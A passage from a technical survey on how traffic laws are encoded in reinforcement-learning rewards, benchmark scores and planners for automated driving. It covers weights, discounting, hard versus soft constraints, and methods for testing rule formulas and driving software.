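| 2 | 1.05 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.37 | 0.68 |

The penalty for ignoring a pedestrian is therefore a third as large when the speed and distance rules also apply, although the situation is probably more dangerous. Two of the three learning algorithms in the study largely remove this effect by dividing the scores in each group by their spread, but Dr. GRPO, which performed best, does not divide by the spread.

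The program also subtracts from the score the squared difference between the proposed action and the automated driver's. Suppose that driver uses full throttle and thereby breaks one of three active rules. Copying its action scores 0.37, while obeying all three rules with no throttle scores $1.05-1=0.05$, so training favours the violation. Smaller corrections do raise the score. On icy roads, the imitating model passed the speed check in 43.6 percent of cases, and fine-tuning raised this to 100 percent.

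Fine-tuning with Dr. GRPO raised the overall pass rate on about 3,600 test images from 92.9 to 97.6 percent. Results on the priority check changed most, from failing whenever it applied to passing every time. The distance check improved only from about 87 to 90 percent, if one converts its average score into a pass rate.

Fine-tuning also reduced the average throttle error against the automated driver from 47 to 19 percent. Some of the improvement in compliance may therefore come from more imitation training, since the reward includes an imitation term. A control run with only that term would have shown how much.

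The tests with one rule removed are also hard to interpret. When Dagda and colleagues left the priority rule out of the reward, the violation rate for that rule rose from 0 to 6.1 percent, which they take as evidence that including a rule mainly improves compliance with that rule. But the priority rule's violation rate also rose to 5.4 percent when they left out the speed rule instead, and to 4.4 percent when they left out the distance rule.

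None of the three checks uses a temporal operator. The logic engine, PyReason, was designed for temporal logic, but here it evaluates one image at a time, together with a short prediction. It therefore can't check that a car has stood still for three seconds at a stop sign, or that it waits until a pedestrian has reached the pavement. The distance check has no grace period after a cut-in, so the agent loses reward for a gap that another driver has just closed, which gives the agent a reason to brake hard. The priority check tests only whether the car begins to slow down as required. A car could satisfy the check in one image, speed up before the next image in which the pedestrian is detected, and satisfy it again.

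The evaluation is similarly limited because the model only predicts actions for recorded images, so its mistakes do not affect what it sees next. Dagda and colleagues acknowledge this and plan tests in which the model controls the car in CARLA.

### How much law the agents learn

The experiments differ widely in how much traffic law they include:

| Work | Traffic law in training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
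| Krasowski and Althoff | Collision rules for ships, in temporal logic | Simulated encounters of two vessels |
| *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* | Three German motorway rules, in STL | Value maps and learning curves |
| Dagda and colleagues | Three Highway Code checks, without temporal operators | Predicted actions on recorded images |
| Bogdoll and colleagues | Staying in the lane, with an assumed exception | Simulated drives past one obstacle |
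| Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025 | A penalty for speeding and red lights, hardly ever active | Simulated drives through junctions |
| Abouelazm and colleagues, 2026 | Lane keeping only; otherwise safety, progress and comfort | Simulated drives through junctions |

The two road agents trained on the most traffic law have the weakest evidence about how they drive. The two junction agents completed many simulated drives, but their rewards mostly measure safety, progress and comfort. A low collision rate is weak evidence that they drive legally, since an agent can take another driver's right of way and still cross the junction safely. The ship experiment combines legal rules with complete simulated voyages. A comparable road experiment would train an agent on the motorway formulas, let it drive, and count its violations of each rule.

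## Setting how much progress a violation is worth

An agent that gains 1 point for each second of progress and loses 10 for each second across a solid line will cross the line for one second whenever doing so gains it more than ten seconds of progress. Every weight on a violation sets a trade-off like this, but developers rarely work it out. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) asked the designers of published driving rewards how they had chosen their weights. Designers replied for eight publications, and all of them had tuned the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably.

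### The price of passing a parked van

Suppose the ego vehicle stops behind the van from the first section, and passing it requires 6 seconds across the solid line. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each second of progress and a penalty of 10 for each second across the line, so the total penalty for passing is 60. The drive lasts a fixed time, so each second of waiting loses a reward of 1. Without discounting, the agent crosses only if the van would block it for more than 60 seconds.

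Discounting changes this result completely. With a factor of 0.99 per step of 0.1 seconds, driving on without interruption forever is worth

$$\frac{0.1}{1-0.99}=10, \qquad\text{while crossing costs}\qquad \frac{1-0.99^{60}}{1-0.99}\approx 45.$$

The agent therefore waits even if the van never moves. The developer meant crossing to be worth one minute of delay, but has in effect banned it. The cost of crossing would have to fall from 10 to about 2.2 per second before the agent would pass even an abandoned van.

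| Discount factor per 0.1 s | Value of all future progress | Cost of crossing | Agent crosses if blocked for more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | unlimited | 60 | 60 s |
| 0.999 | 100 | 58 | 87 s |
| 0.99 | 10 | 45 | never |

A factor of 0.999 per tenth of a second is nearly the same as 0.99 per second. So if an engineer raises the decision rate from one to ten per second but leaves the factor at 0.99, the agent moves from the second row to the third without the engineer changing any weight.

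The fixed duration also matters. If the drive instead ends at a destination and the agent is rewarded for distance, waiting only delays the same reward. An agent that doesn't discount future rewards would then wait an hour behind the van, unless the developer also penalized it for time.

Progress has no natural value either. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. A reward proportional to distance is the same for both, but most passengers would prefer the second.

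The agent must also estimate how long the van will stay. A driver unloading parcels may leave in a minute, while a broken-down van may stay all afternoon. If the agent's observations don't include cues such as an open rear door or a warning triangle, it can only rely on how long vans stayed on average in its training data.

### The same van under a budget or a ranking

A budget replaces the price with an allowance. Suppose the agent may spend an average of 6 seconds per drive across the line, enough for one pass, and every drive contains two obstructions:

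| Obstruction | Time saved by crossing for 6 s |
|---|---|
| Parked van, with a clear view of the oncoming lane | 90 s |
| Slow tractor before a blind bend | 200 s |

The agent uses its budget for crossing the solid line to pass the tractor, because it gains most there. It waits behind the van, even though crossing there would be much safer and, in Britain, legal. The collision cost may discourage the agent from passing the tractor, but the solid-line budget encourages it to pass.

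The budget also implies a penalty for each second of crossing, measured in progress. Any penalty between 15 and 33 per second would produce the same behaviour, and the multiplier method from the previous section searches for such a value. If the developer removes the tractor from the training routes, the agent can use the allowance to pass the van, and the implied penalty falls to 15 or less. The penalty for crossing the line to pass a van therefore depends on what else the agent meets in training, which is hard to justify to anyone who asks why the car crossed.

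Strict priority sets no exchange rate between time and violations, so it ignores how long the car would have to wait. Suppose "do not stay blocked" ranks above the line rule, as blockage does in the rulebook of Censi and colleagues, and the blockage score counts every second of standing still. The car then crosses the line to avoid even a five-second wait. If the line rule ranks higher, the car waits for as long as the blockage lasts. A developer can soften the first ranking by keeping the blockage score at zero for the first two minutes. This brings back an exchange rate of two minutes for one crossing, but a lawyer can read it directly in the rule.

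### Should a traffic law be a cost or a constraint?

*Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton's chapter in the 2015 book *Autonomes Fahren*, describes controllers that choose steering commands by minimizing a cost, such as the sum of squared distances from a desired path. A designer can add a traffic law to such a controller as a constraint that no command may break, or as another term in the cost. Gerdes and Thornton propose constraints to prevent collisions and costs for breaking the rules of the road.

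Their case for costs uses the example of an obstacle in the lane. If the lane boundary is a constraint, the car stops and cannot continue. Stopping may be safest for that car alone, but the car and the obstacle then form a larger obstacle for everyone behind them. If the boundary is a cost, the car can go around through the oncoming lane or over the shoulder, whichever has the lower cost.

The cost can also vary along the road, just as road authorities allow passing only on some stretches. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* warns against lowering the cost where the car couldn't see oncoming traffic in time, however much of a hurry the passenger is in. Such a cost would correctly handle the tractor before the blind bend. Many rewards lack this flexibility, and Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, list insensitivity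 to the driving context among the weaknesses of existing designs.

Thornton's dissertation, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, compares rule-based and cost-based designs in experiments with an autonomous vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. It uses virtue ethics to help choose the weights for following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. This gives a designer reasons to prefer one weight to another, but it can hardly determine whether a violation should count as much as 60 seconds of delay or 90.

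*Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* supports treating traffic rules as costs, but with some reservations. It points out that people tolerate and sometimes expect small breaches from human drivers, but calls the idea of programming a robot to bend the law systematically somewhat unsettling. Google had already programmed its cars to exceed the posted speed limit at the operator's command.

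Gerdes has since argued strongly for constraints. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he says that people hold automated vehicles accountable by having them obey traffic law. He sees no legal basis for the "naturalistic" driving that some in the industry prefer, in which the car speeds if the humans around it are speeding. He thinks an automated vehicle should break a traffic rule only when necessary to avoid a collision. He adds that the law is largely consistent with this, so a car that crosses a double yellow line into an empty lane to avoid hitting a cyclist may violate the traffic code without breaking the law.

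This argument is stronger for a fleet. A driver who crosses a solid line makes one decision and is responsible for it, whereas a company that sets the penalty for crossing in a driving policy decides in advance for thousands of cars every day. After an accident, the company would have to explain to a court why saving a passenger a minute justified the violation.

Gerdes's exception doesn't cover the parked van, because the car can avoid a collision by waiting. Whether constraints would leave the car stuck behind it depends on the local law. Britain permits the pass if the road is clear. Washington State lets drivers go left of the centre when an obstruction makes this necessary, even in a no-passing zone, if they give way to oncoming traffic. If the developer includes these exceptions in the formula, the car can pass lawfully, and the developer doesn't need to weigh a violation against progress.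 In Germany the line rule lists no such exception. The general law on regulatory offences excuses a breach that averts a present danger, if the interest it protects clearly outweighs the one it harms, but this wouldn't excuse crossing the line because a passenger is late.

Much of the argument for treating traffic rules as costs is therefore an argument for writing their exceptions properly. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) likewise say that in most ordinary situations a vehicle can meet the public's expectations of mobility, safety and legality together, and they treat conflicts between these as exceptional.

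For the remaining cases, a constraint seems the better default for rules about oncoming traffic, since a wrongly set cost can get someone killed. With a constraint, the car will occasionally have a long wait behind a van on a German road, which a remote operator could shorten by finding another route or having the van moved. Costs are still useful when every available manoeuvre breaks some rule, because they let the car choose the least serious breach.

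### Planners with hard and soft rules

Two planners published in 2026 combine constraints and costs. *Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (Manas and Paschke, 2026) divides STL rules into hard rules, which the planned trajectory must satisfy, and soft rules, which add to its cost. It uses model predictive control (MPC), in which the planner optimizes the next few seconds, carries out the first step and plans again.

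| Rule | Hard part | Soft part |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | At least 1.5 m from each other road user, plus a small buffer | Preferably 6 m |
| Speed | At most 25 m/s | Preferably at most 20 m/s |
| Giving way at a junction | None beyond the distance rule | Extra distance from crossing traffic |
| No passing | None | High cost for leaving the initial lane |

If another vehicle may either yield or proceed, the hard distance rule applies to both predictions. If the optimizer finds no solution, the planner drops most of the soft terms and tries again, but keeps the hard rules and the no-passing cost. If that also fails, an emergency control takes over.

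Manas and Paschke ran 50 simulated episodes in each of six scenarios. The full planner had no collisions or recorded violations in its 300 episodes. A soft-only version, without hard distance constraints, broke a rule in 20 episodes (6.7 percent) and collided in 9 (3.0 percent). Nearly all of these episodes came from one scenario, a difficult left turn, where this version broke a rule in 38 percent of episodes and collided in 18 percent.

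This is good evidence for a hard minimum distance. We can't conclude much from it about whether traffic laws should be hard constraints, because every version in the comparison had the same upper speed limit and treated the no-passing rule as a cost. In the no-passing scenario, the soft-only version reached its goal in all 50 episodes without a violation. The 1.5-metre distance is also there to prevent collisions, since a legal following distance at 25 m/s would be much longer. Gerdes and Thornton favour costs for traffic rules, but they too would make collision avoidance a hard constraint.

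The planner's trade-off between lane position and progress also changes with distance to the goal. The progress cost grows with the square of that distance, so moving one metre closer reduces the cost by 199 units at 100 metres but only 19 at 10 metres, before weighting. The lane cost doesn't change in the same way, so the planner will leave its lane for a smaller gain in distance when the goal is far away, even though the law and the danger are the same.

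The planner in *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) starts by treating all its STL rules as constraints. It relaxes them only when no trajectory satisfies every rule, and each only up to a fixed limit. For example, a required distance of 2 metres might drop to 1 metre, but no further. Among the relaxed trajectories, it looks for Pareto optimal ones, meaning that no other trajectory lowers the risk for one road user without raising it for another. It then selects the one closest to its original control commands.

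In their first experiment, an ambulance is close behind the ego vehicle when a hidden pedestrian steps out at a junction. When the ego vehicle braked suddenly, it collided with the ambulance. A method that relaxed the rules as little as possible in total nearly hit the pedestrian. The Pareto method relaxed the lane rule and passed the pedestrian with room to spare. The example supports their objection to repairs that consider only the ego vehicle.

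This planner would wait behind the parked van if its rules covered only the lane and safe distances, because stopping satisfies all of them and so the repair never starts. It would leave the lane to avoid danger but not to save time, which is close to Gerdes's later position. Once the repair starts, relaxing the lane rule adds no penalty. If the risks to others are equal, the planner treats crossing the line by the full permitted amount the same as crossing it by a centimetre, except for its preference for the original commands.

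Wu and Lyu's method is also far from ready for use on the road. With the finest grid they tested, a repair took 2.7 seconds in the junction experiment and 44.8 seconds in a motorway experiment, while the simulated vehicle needed a new command every 0.1 seconds.

### What collision rate does a reward accept?

Knox and colleagues developed a test that reveals one of these exchange rates in any driving reward. It compares three trajectories. In the first, the car crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it stays parked. In the third, it arrives safely. People prefer the third to the second and the second to the first. If the reward agrees, there is some probability $p$ of arriving at which it rates a risky drive and staying parked as equal:

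$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{arrives})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crashes}).$$

$G$ is the undiscounted total reward of a trajectory. Knox and colleagues convert $p$ into kilometres per collision by multiplying the route length by $p/(1-p)+0.5$. The term $p/(1-p)$ is the number of successful drives per crash, and the 0.5 adds the half drive before the crash.

For example, suppose completing a 10-kilometre drive scores 600, staying parked scores 0 and a collision subtracts 1,000. Crashing halfway then scores $300-1{,}000=-700$. Driving and staying parked have the same expected score when the probability of finishing the drive is $p\approx0.54$. This is 1.17 successful drives per crash, or about 16.7 kilometres per collision, and a policy that crashes less often than this scores better than a parked car.

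With a reward this simple, the calculation is the collision penalty divided by the reward per kilometre, here $1{,}000/60$. To require at least 500,000 kilometres between collisions, the developer would need a penalty of 30 million. If the penalty were below 300, the certain crash would earn a higher total reward than staying parked.

Nine of the published reward functions gave enough detail for this test. Seven gave the crash a higher reward than the parked car. Even the strictest of the nine would allow a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated for a drunk US driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game and shouldn't have to meet this standard. The estimate is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

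The calculation is just as useful for rewards newer than those the survey covers. In the 2025 reward of Abouelazm and colleagues, a step at full progress earns up to 1, and the penalty for a collision at top speed equals a weight that they tuned by experiment. If one ignores discounting and the other terms, such as the risk penalty, that weight is the number of full-progress steps needed to offset the collision.

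Developers have a practical reason to set collision penalties low early in training, when an agent crashes so often that it would learn never to move under a realistic penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty to its proper value as the agent improves. A developer could raise the penalty for crossing a solid line in the same way, but would have to use the final penalty when checking how much progress offsets a crossing.

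The test also works for traffic rules. In the example above, a cost of 60 per illegal crossing means that one crossing offsets a kilometre of progress. A lawyer can discuss this trade-off without knowing anything about reinforcement learning.

Knox and colleagues also make the more basic objection that penalties for overlapping the opposite lane are reward shaping, which means rewarding a way of driving instead of the result it is supposed to bring. Such a penalty can backfire when leaving the lane would be safer. But they also list obeying the law as a result that matters in its own right, so a cost for crossing a solid line is legitimate if it measures illegality. If the developer meant it to measure danger, it may count a risk that the collision term already counts.

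Knox and colleagues propose expressing all these terms in money. Suppose a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour. The 60-second penalty for passing the van then equals 33 cents. If one crossing in ten million killed someone, the expected loss per crossing would be $1.16, or about three and a half minutes of waiting, based on the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for a statistical life. This death rate is invented, and a real one would vary greatly with visibility and traffic.

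Money works less well as a measure of the illegality itself. Legal penalties include fines, time lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison, but they leave out the harm to other people. A developer who used the expected fine would also give a violation less weight wherever the police rarely enforce the rule.

### Exchange rates in benchmark scores

Benchmarks also set how much progress a violation is worth, and researchers who compete on them tune their agents accordingly. In the original training reward for the CARLA simulator, as Knox and colleagues list it, a metre of progress adds 1 and moving entirely into the other lane subtracts 2. The penalty is based on the change in overlap with that lane, so the agent gets the 2 back when it returns. Without discounting, an agent that passes a van therefore receives no net penalty for using the other lane, whether it stays there for six seconds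 or sixty.

CARLA's later public leaderboard multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, about 0.7 for running a red light. An agent stuck at a faulty light halfway along the route scores 50 if it waits and about 70 if it runs the light and finishes. If the light is 80 percent of the way along, waiting scores 80 and running the light still scores about 70. Running the light therefore raises the agent's score early in the route but lowers it near the end.

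The nuPlan benchmark, which replays recorded city traffic, multiplies some terms of its score and averages others. Driving against the traffic for more than 6 metres within one second sets the whole score to zero, and driving 2 to 6 metres halves it. A car that passes the van through the oncoming lane therefore scores zero at 8 m/s, loses half its score at 5 m/s and loses nothing below 2 m/s. The score is also zero if the car makes less than a fifth of the recorded driver's progress, so if the recorded driver passed the van, a car that waits behind it may score no better than one that passes at 8 m/s. Among the averaged terms, progress has weight 5 and the speed limit has weight 4, so the worst speeding score lowers the total as much as losing 80 percent of the progress score.

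NAVSIM scores plans of a few seconds on recorded scenes. In its second version, the penalties for driving against traffic and running red lights multiply the score, as the collision penalty does. Lane keeping is an averaged term with weight 2, against 5 for progress, so failing it lowers the score as much as losing 40 percent of the progress score. This version also doesn't count some violations if the human driver in the recording committed them too. This is sensible when the human had to leave the lane to pass a van, but the agent also avoids the penalty when the human drove badly.

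| Score | Violation | Equivalent in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Original CARLA reward | Moving entirely into the other lane | 2 m, repaid on return |
| CARLA leaderboard | One red light | About 30% of the progress made by the end |
| nuPlan | More than 6 m against traffic in one second | No amount is enough |
| nuPlan | Worst score for speeding | 80% of the progress score |
| NAVSIM, second version | Failing lane keeping | 40% of the progress score |

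None of these terms distinguishes a solid line from a dashed one, so a high score doesn't show that an agent respects solid lines. Agents tuned to different benchmarks may also assign very different penalties to the same manoeuvre.

### Who may set the rate

American regulators haven't published any figure for how much progress a violation is worth. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency for vehicle safety, opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's supervised driving system had run red lights and driven against traffic. The same month, the agency began investigating Waymo's driverless taxis after one drove around a stopped school bus, and in December Waymo announced a software recall over the problem. The agency was treating patterns of traffic violations as possible safety defects, and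 a company would be unlikely to resolve such an investigation by showing how much time its cars had saved.

California handles violations by driverless cars through the police and the permit system. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. From July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 lets officers send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which records the violation but sets no penalty. The manufacturer must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits for automated vehicles.

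Someone still has to decide how much progress a violation is worth when neither regulators nor police notice it. Manufacturers decide this now, although they profit from shorter journeys. Passengers would be no better a choice, because they save time while people in the oncoming lane bear much of the risk. Knox and colleagues include pedestrians, residents and regulators among the people whose interests the reward should reflect, and they expect the right balance to differ between regions.

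*Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed et al., 2021) argues that automated vehicles should be able to break traffic rules, for example by speeding or mounting the pavement, to reduce risk on the road. It suggests "ethical goal functions" to guide such decisions. It considers current traffic rules unsuitable for these vehicles but opposes writing a separate set for them. Even under this proposal, saving the passenger a minute would not justify a breach.

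A regulator should therefore decide which rules a vehicle may break and for what reasons, as Censi and colleagues propose for the most important priorities. Legislators can add exceptions where a rule strands vehicles needlessly. Developers can reasonably set the trade-offs between lawful options, such as how long to wait for a larger gap. Where the law leaves developers to decide how much progress a violation is worth, they should publish that value in terms others can check, for instance "crosses a solid line for six seconds to avoid a wait of more than two minutes". They should calculate it with the discount factor used in training, since discounting can mean that a vehicle intended to break a rule to avoid a wait of more than 60 seconds never breaks it.

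## Testing the formulas and the trained agent

A test of a trained agent counts how often it violates a formula, so an error in the formula makes the count wrong. Developers should therefore test the formula first, on driving unrelated to the agent.

### Cases with known verdicts

The short example scenes that lawyers judge when they review a rule can also serve as test cases, if the lawyers write down their verdicts before anyone runs the monitor. If two lawyers disagree about a scene, the law is probably unclear there, and the developer should record which reading the formula follows. For the safe-distance rule R_G1, with both vehicles at 30 m/s and a required gap of 11.1 metres, a small set of cases could look like this:

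| Case | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| Gap of 20 m, no cut-in | kept |
| Gap of 6 m, no cut-in | broken |
| Gap of 6 m, 2 s after a cut-in began | kept |
| Gap of 6 m, 4 s after a cut-in began that took less than 1 s | broken |
| Gap of 6 m, 4 s after a cut-in began that is still going on | broken |

The developer can check whether the test cases are good enough by deliberately introducing an error into the formula, which software engineers call mutation testing. Suppose someone deletes the term that starts the grace period at the beginning of the cut-in. Only the last of the five verdicts changes, so without a slow cut-in among the cases, nobody would notice the error.

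*Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests three Chinese rules on simulated scenes of this kind. In one scene, the ego vehicle moved one lane to the right twice, 0.9 seconds apart, although the paper's version of the rule requires ten seconds between two changes in the same direction. The checker reported a violation at the second change but not at the first. Both results matter, because a checker that always reported a violation would also catch every real one.

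### Comparing a formula with a second version

Hand-written test cases cover only the situations that somebody thought of, so to cover the rest, Wan and colleagues also wrote the lane-change rule as a state machine. The machine stores the direction, left or right, of the car's last lane change. If the car starts another change in the same direction, the machine reports a violation. If the car changes lanes in the other direction, the machine stores that direction instead. It clears the stored direction after ten seconds without a change.

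They deliberately included a faulty formula to see whether the comparison would expose it. Its half for left changes amounts to

$$G\big(\text{crosses left}\Rightarrow\neg\,O_{(0,10]}\,\text{crosses left}\big),$$

so a car may not cross a line to the left if it did so at any time in the previous ten seconds. The formula looks right, and it gives the right answer in most cases:

| Lane changes | State machine | Faulty formula |
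|---|---|---|
| Left at 0 s, left at 12 s | no violation | no violation |
| Left at 0 s, left at 6 s | violation at 6 s | violation at 6 s |
| Left at 0, 4 and 8 s | violations at 4 s and 8 s | violations at 4 s and 8 s |
| Left at 0 s, right at 4 s, left at 8 s | no violation | violation at 8 s |

In the last row, the car returns to its old lane before moving left again, so it has not crossed two lanes in a row. The corrected formula no longer treats two left changes as a conflict if the car changes to the right between them.

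This is equivalence checking, which engineers normally use to compare two designs of a computer chip. A program called a model checker searches every possible sequence of events for one on which the formula and the state machine disagree. With sequences of 25 seconds and one state per second, it found 16,666,625 states, and the corrected formula agreed with the state machine in all of them. Wan's group also used the model checker to test three properties, such as "three quick changes to the left count as two violations". The faulty formula failed the property about a change in the opposite direction.

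The two versions can agree and both be wrong. A driver who weaves left and right every two seconds for a minute passes both, and only a lawyer can say whether another rule covers the weaving. Wan and colleagues admit that they can't guarantee that the state machine is accurate, but they consider it easy to compare with the original rule. The check would be stronger if the person who writes the state machine worked from the concretized rule and had never seen the formula. The check takes the truth value of "crosses left" as an input, so it wouldn't find a mistake in how a program calculates that value from positions.

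### Rules that never applied

Recorded traffic contains scenes that nobody designed, but it may not contain the scenes a rule applies to. An "if–then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, which is called vacuous satisfaction. In the highD motorway recordings, the emergency-lane rule scored 100 percent because the situation it covers never arose. A formula that required drivers in congestion to do something else would also have scored 100 percent.

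The bans on stopping and on turning or reversing also scored 100 percent, because they applied nearly all the time and no driver stopped, turned or reversed. Maierhofer and colleagues conclude from these results that the rules raise no false alarms. That is reasonable for the two bans, but the recordings can't show whether the monitor would notice a car that did reverse. The researchers handled the rule on vehicles entering from a ramp better, by leaving it out of the results because the recordings contain no ramps.

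Anyone who reports compliance should therefore also report how often each rule applied. Here is an invented result for 1,000 drives:

| Rule | Drives where it applied | Drives where the agent broke it | Compliance, all drives | Compliance where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 1,000 | 40 | 96% | 96% |
| Emergency lane | 4 | 2 | 99.8% | 50% |

Without the second column, the emergency-lane rule looks like the agent's best.

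A perfect score is also stronger evidence when the count is higher. If a rule applied in $n$ independent situations and the agent never broke it, the true violation rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95 percent confidence. This upper limit is 1 percent after 300 situations but about 14 percent after 20. Following the same lorry for 300 time steps counts as only one situation.

### Searching for failures

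Rare situations take a long time to occur by chance, so testers search for them. In falsification, a tester describes a scene with ranges instead of fixed values, such as another car approaching a junction at 7 to 10 m/s. To find the worst failure it can, a program picks values from the ranges, simulates the drive, scores the violations and uses the score to pick the next values.

The search depends on the score. If the score only records whether the agent collided, a near miss and an easy pass score the same, so nothing directs the program towards drives similar to the near miss. If the score adds up all violations equally, the program may concentrate on drives with a lot of hard braking and never search for a collision. The error value described earlier weights each rule by how many rules rank below it, which steers the search towards violations of high-priority rules.

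A failure found this way proves that the agent can fail, but the share of failing runs is not an accident rate, because the program deliberately searches for failures. Some failures may also be unavoidable, for instance if a pedestrian steps out three metres in front of the car. A tester can check this by giving a planner full knowledge of the scene and having it search for any trajectory that obeys the rule.

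### ScenicRules

The benchmark *ScenicRules*, by Chang and colleagues, combines falsification with a ranked set of 19 driving objectives. Two concern collisions, and two concern leaving the road or driving on the wrong side. Three cover early signs of danger, such as a short time to collision, and five cover clearance to people and vehicles. The rest are the speed limit, lane keeping, lane centring, progress and three measures of comfort. No objective covers traffic lights, stop signs or right of way, so an agent that runs a red light at an empty junction can still meet all 19.

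The benchmark has 227 scenarios, written in Scenic, a language that lets testers give ranges for speeds and positions. Of these, 200 are common situations, half with two other vehicles and half with a pedestrian as well. With the pedestrian, there are 3,232 feasible combinations of road users' positions and actions. A program selected 100 of them by repeatedly adding the combination that differed most from those already chosen. Every combination it left out differs from at least one selected combination in no more than two of seven attributes.

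The selected set includes every pairing of another vehicle's position with its manoeuvre, but it may not include each pairing with every manoeuvre of the ego vehicle. An oncoming car turning left poses a different problem for an ego vehicle going straight than for one also turning left.

The other 27 scenarios come from collision reports that companies testing automated vehicles file with the California Department of Motor Vehicles. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, took about 30 seconds to turn a one-paragraph summary of each report into a Scenic program, and people usually made small corrections afterward.

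In the comparison with human votes described earlier, tuning the rules' thresholds raised agreement only from 80.9 to 81.8 percent. Chang's group also changed the definitions of some rules and ran the comparison again:

| Change to the formulas | Agreement with people | Preferences that changed | Pairs where a different rule decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97% | – | – |
| Add up all clearance shortfalls instead of using the largest | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
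| Define "ahead", "left" and "right" by the car's heading instead of its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Require only the car's centre to be on the correct side | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

In the third row, a different rule decided 251 comparisons, yet agreement with people changed by less than one percentage point. Human preferences between whole trajectories are therefore a poor test of whether a single formula is right, and cases with known verdicts for that formula are a much better one.

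Chang and colleagues tested two agents in the MetaDrive simulator: a rule-based planner that follows a given path, and a policy trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. Each agent drove every scenario 30 times with different values, for a total of 6,810 drives per agent. At about 20 seconds per drive, that takes roughly 38 hours per agent.

| Scenarios | Agent | Drives with any violation | Mean error value (0 to 1) | Different combinations of broken rules |
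|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 | 168 |
| | PPO | 96.9% | 0.134 | 205 |
| Common, with pedestrian | Rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 | 291 |
| | PPO | 97.7% | 0.161 | 350 |
| Near-accident, no pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 | 144 |
| | PPO | 96.5% | 0.252 | 100 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 | 32 |
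| | PPO | 92.7% | 0.105 | 40 |

The trained policy broke every rule at least once, and the rule-based planner broke all but one. The planner did slightly better than the trained policy in common situations but much worse in near-accident ones, perhaps because a planner that follows a given path can't steer around a sudden obstacle. The trained policy may also have sometimes stopped or left the road before it reached the dangerous moment. Progress figures for each agent would help to tell these explanations apart.

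A drive counts as a failure if the agent breaks any rule, including one about comfort, so the percentages don't show how serious the failures were. The mean error value only partly solves this. In a strict list of 14 rules, breaking only the top rule gives an error value of 0.50, and breaking only the third gives 0.125. A mean of 0.127 could mean that every drive broke the third rule, or that a quarter of the drives ended in a collision and the rest were almost clean. Some rules in the benchmark share a rank, so its exact weights differ, but the ambiguity is the same. A table of violations for each rule would remove it.

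The search found two failures in a scenario where the ego vehicle goes straight through a junction while an oncoming vehicle turns left. In one run, they collide. In another, the ego vehicle avoids the collision by swerving but ends up off the road and on the wrong side. Chang's group say the ego vehicle failed to yield in the collision. But where people drive on the right, a driver turning left normally has to yield to oncoming traffic, so the ego vehicle had priority unless signs or signals said otherwise. A benchmark with a right-of-way rule could have distinguished the ego vehicle's faults from the other driver's.

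### Driving software against Chinese traffic law

*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) tests Apollo, Baidu's complete driving software, against 24 Chinese traffic laws in a simulator. The laws are written in a language based on STL. This language describes the scene from the driver's seat, with terms such as "stop line within 2 metres ahead", so the same formula works on any map.

Their program generates many varied test drives, a technique called fuzzing. It looks for different ways to break each law, since a developer learns little from seeing the same failure repeatedly. Apollo violated 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 of the generated drives caused accidents. In one drive, the car had reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed on red. In another, it rushed through a yellow light although it had room to stop, and caused an accident.

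These are real faults, but the count of 14 depends on the formulas. Article 38 of the Chinese regulations permits vehicles to pass on green, but the formula requires a car at the line to be moving within two time steps if nobody with priority is ahead. A car that waits because the road beyond the junction is full therefore breaks the formula. The formula treats the permission to turn right on red the same way. Sun and colleagues explain that they had to settle such ambiguities somehow, and they let users change the time limit, but a longer limit would still turn a permission into a requirement.

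The red-light formula has the opposite weakness. It requires the car's speed to fall below 0.5 km/h within three steps, but doesn't restrict where the car stops. A car that stops two metres past the line seems to satisfy it.

Later tools find violations more effectively. *ROMAN* (2026) uses a language model to rate how risky each violation is and favours scenes likely to cause the riskiest ones. It produced violations of all 81 clauses of Chinese traffic law that it covered. At junctions of two-way roads, *LawBreaker* missed 8 of these clauses and another tool, ABLE, missed 3. The share of high-risk violations was 18.25 percent for *ROMAN*, 15.5 percent for ABLE and 1.75 percent for *LawBreaker*. If the language model's ratings also defined "high-risk", this comparison favoured *ROMAN*, which used those ratings to guide its search.

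*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) also uses a language model to convert the laws into constraints on scenes. Its tool made Apollo break all ten regulations tested. The best earlier tool made it break nine, and the others no more than three. Such results compare search tools, so a regulator can't use them to judge whether Apollo drives better or worse than other software.

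### Keeping the formula and missing its purpose

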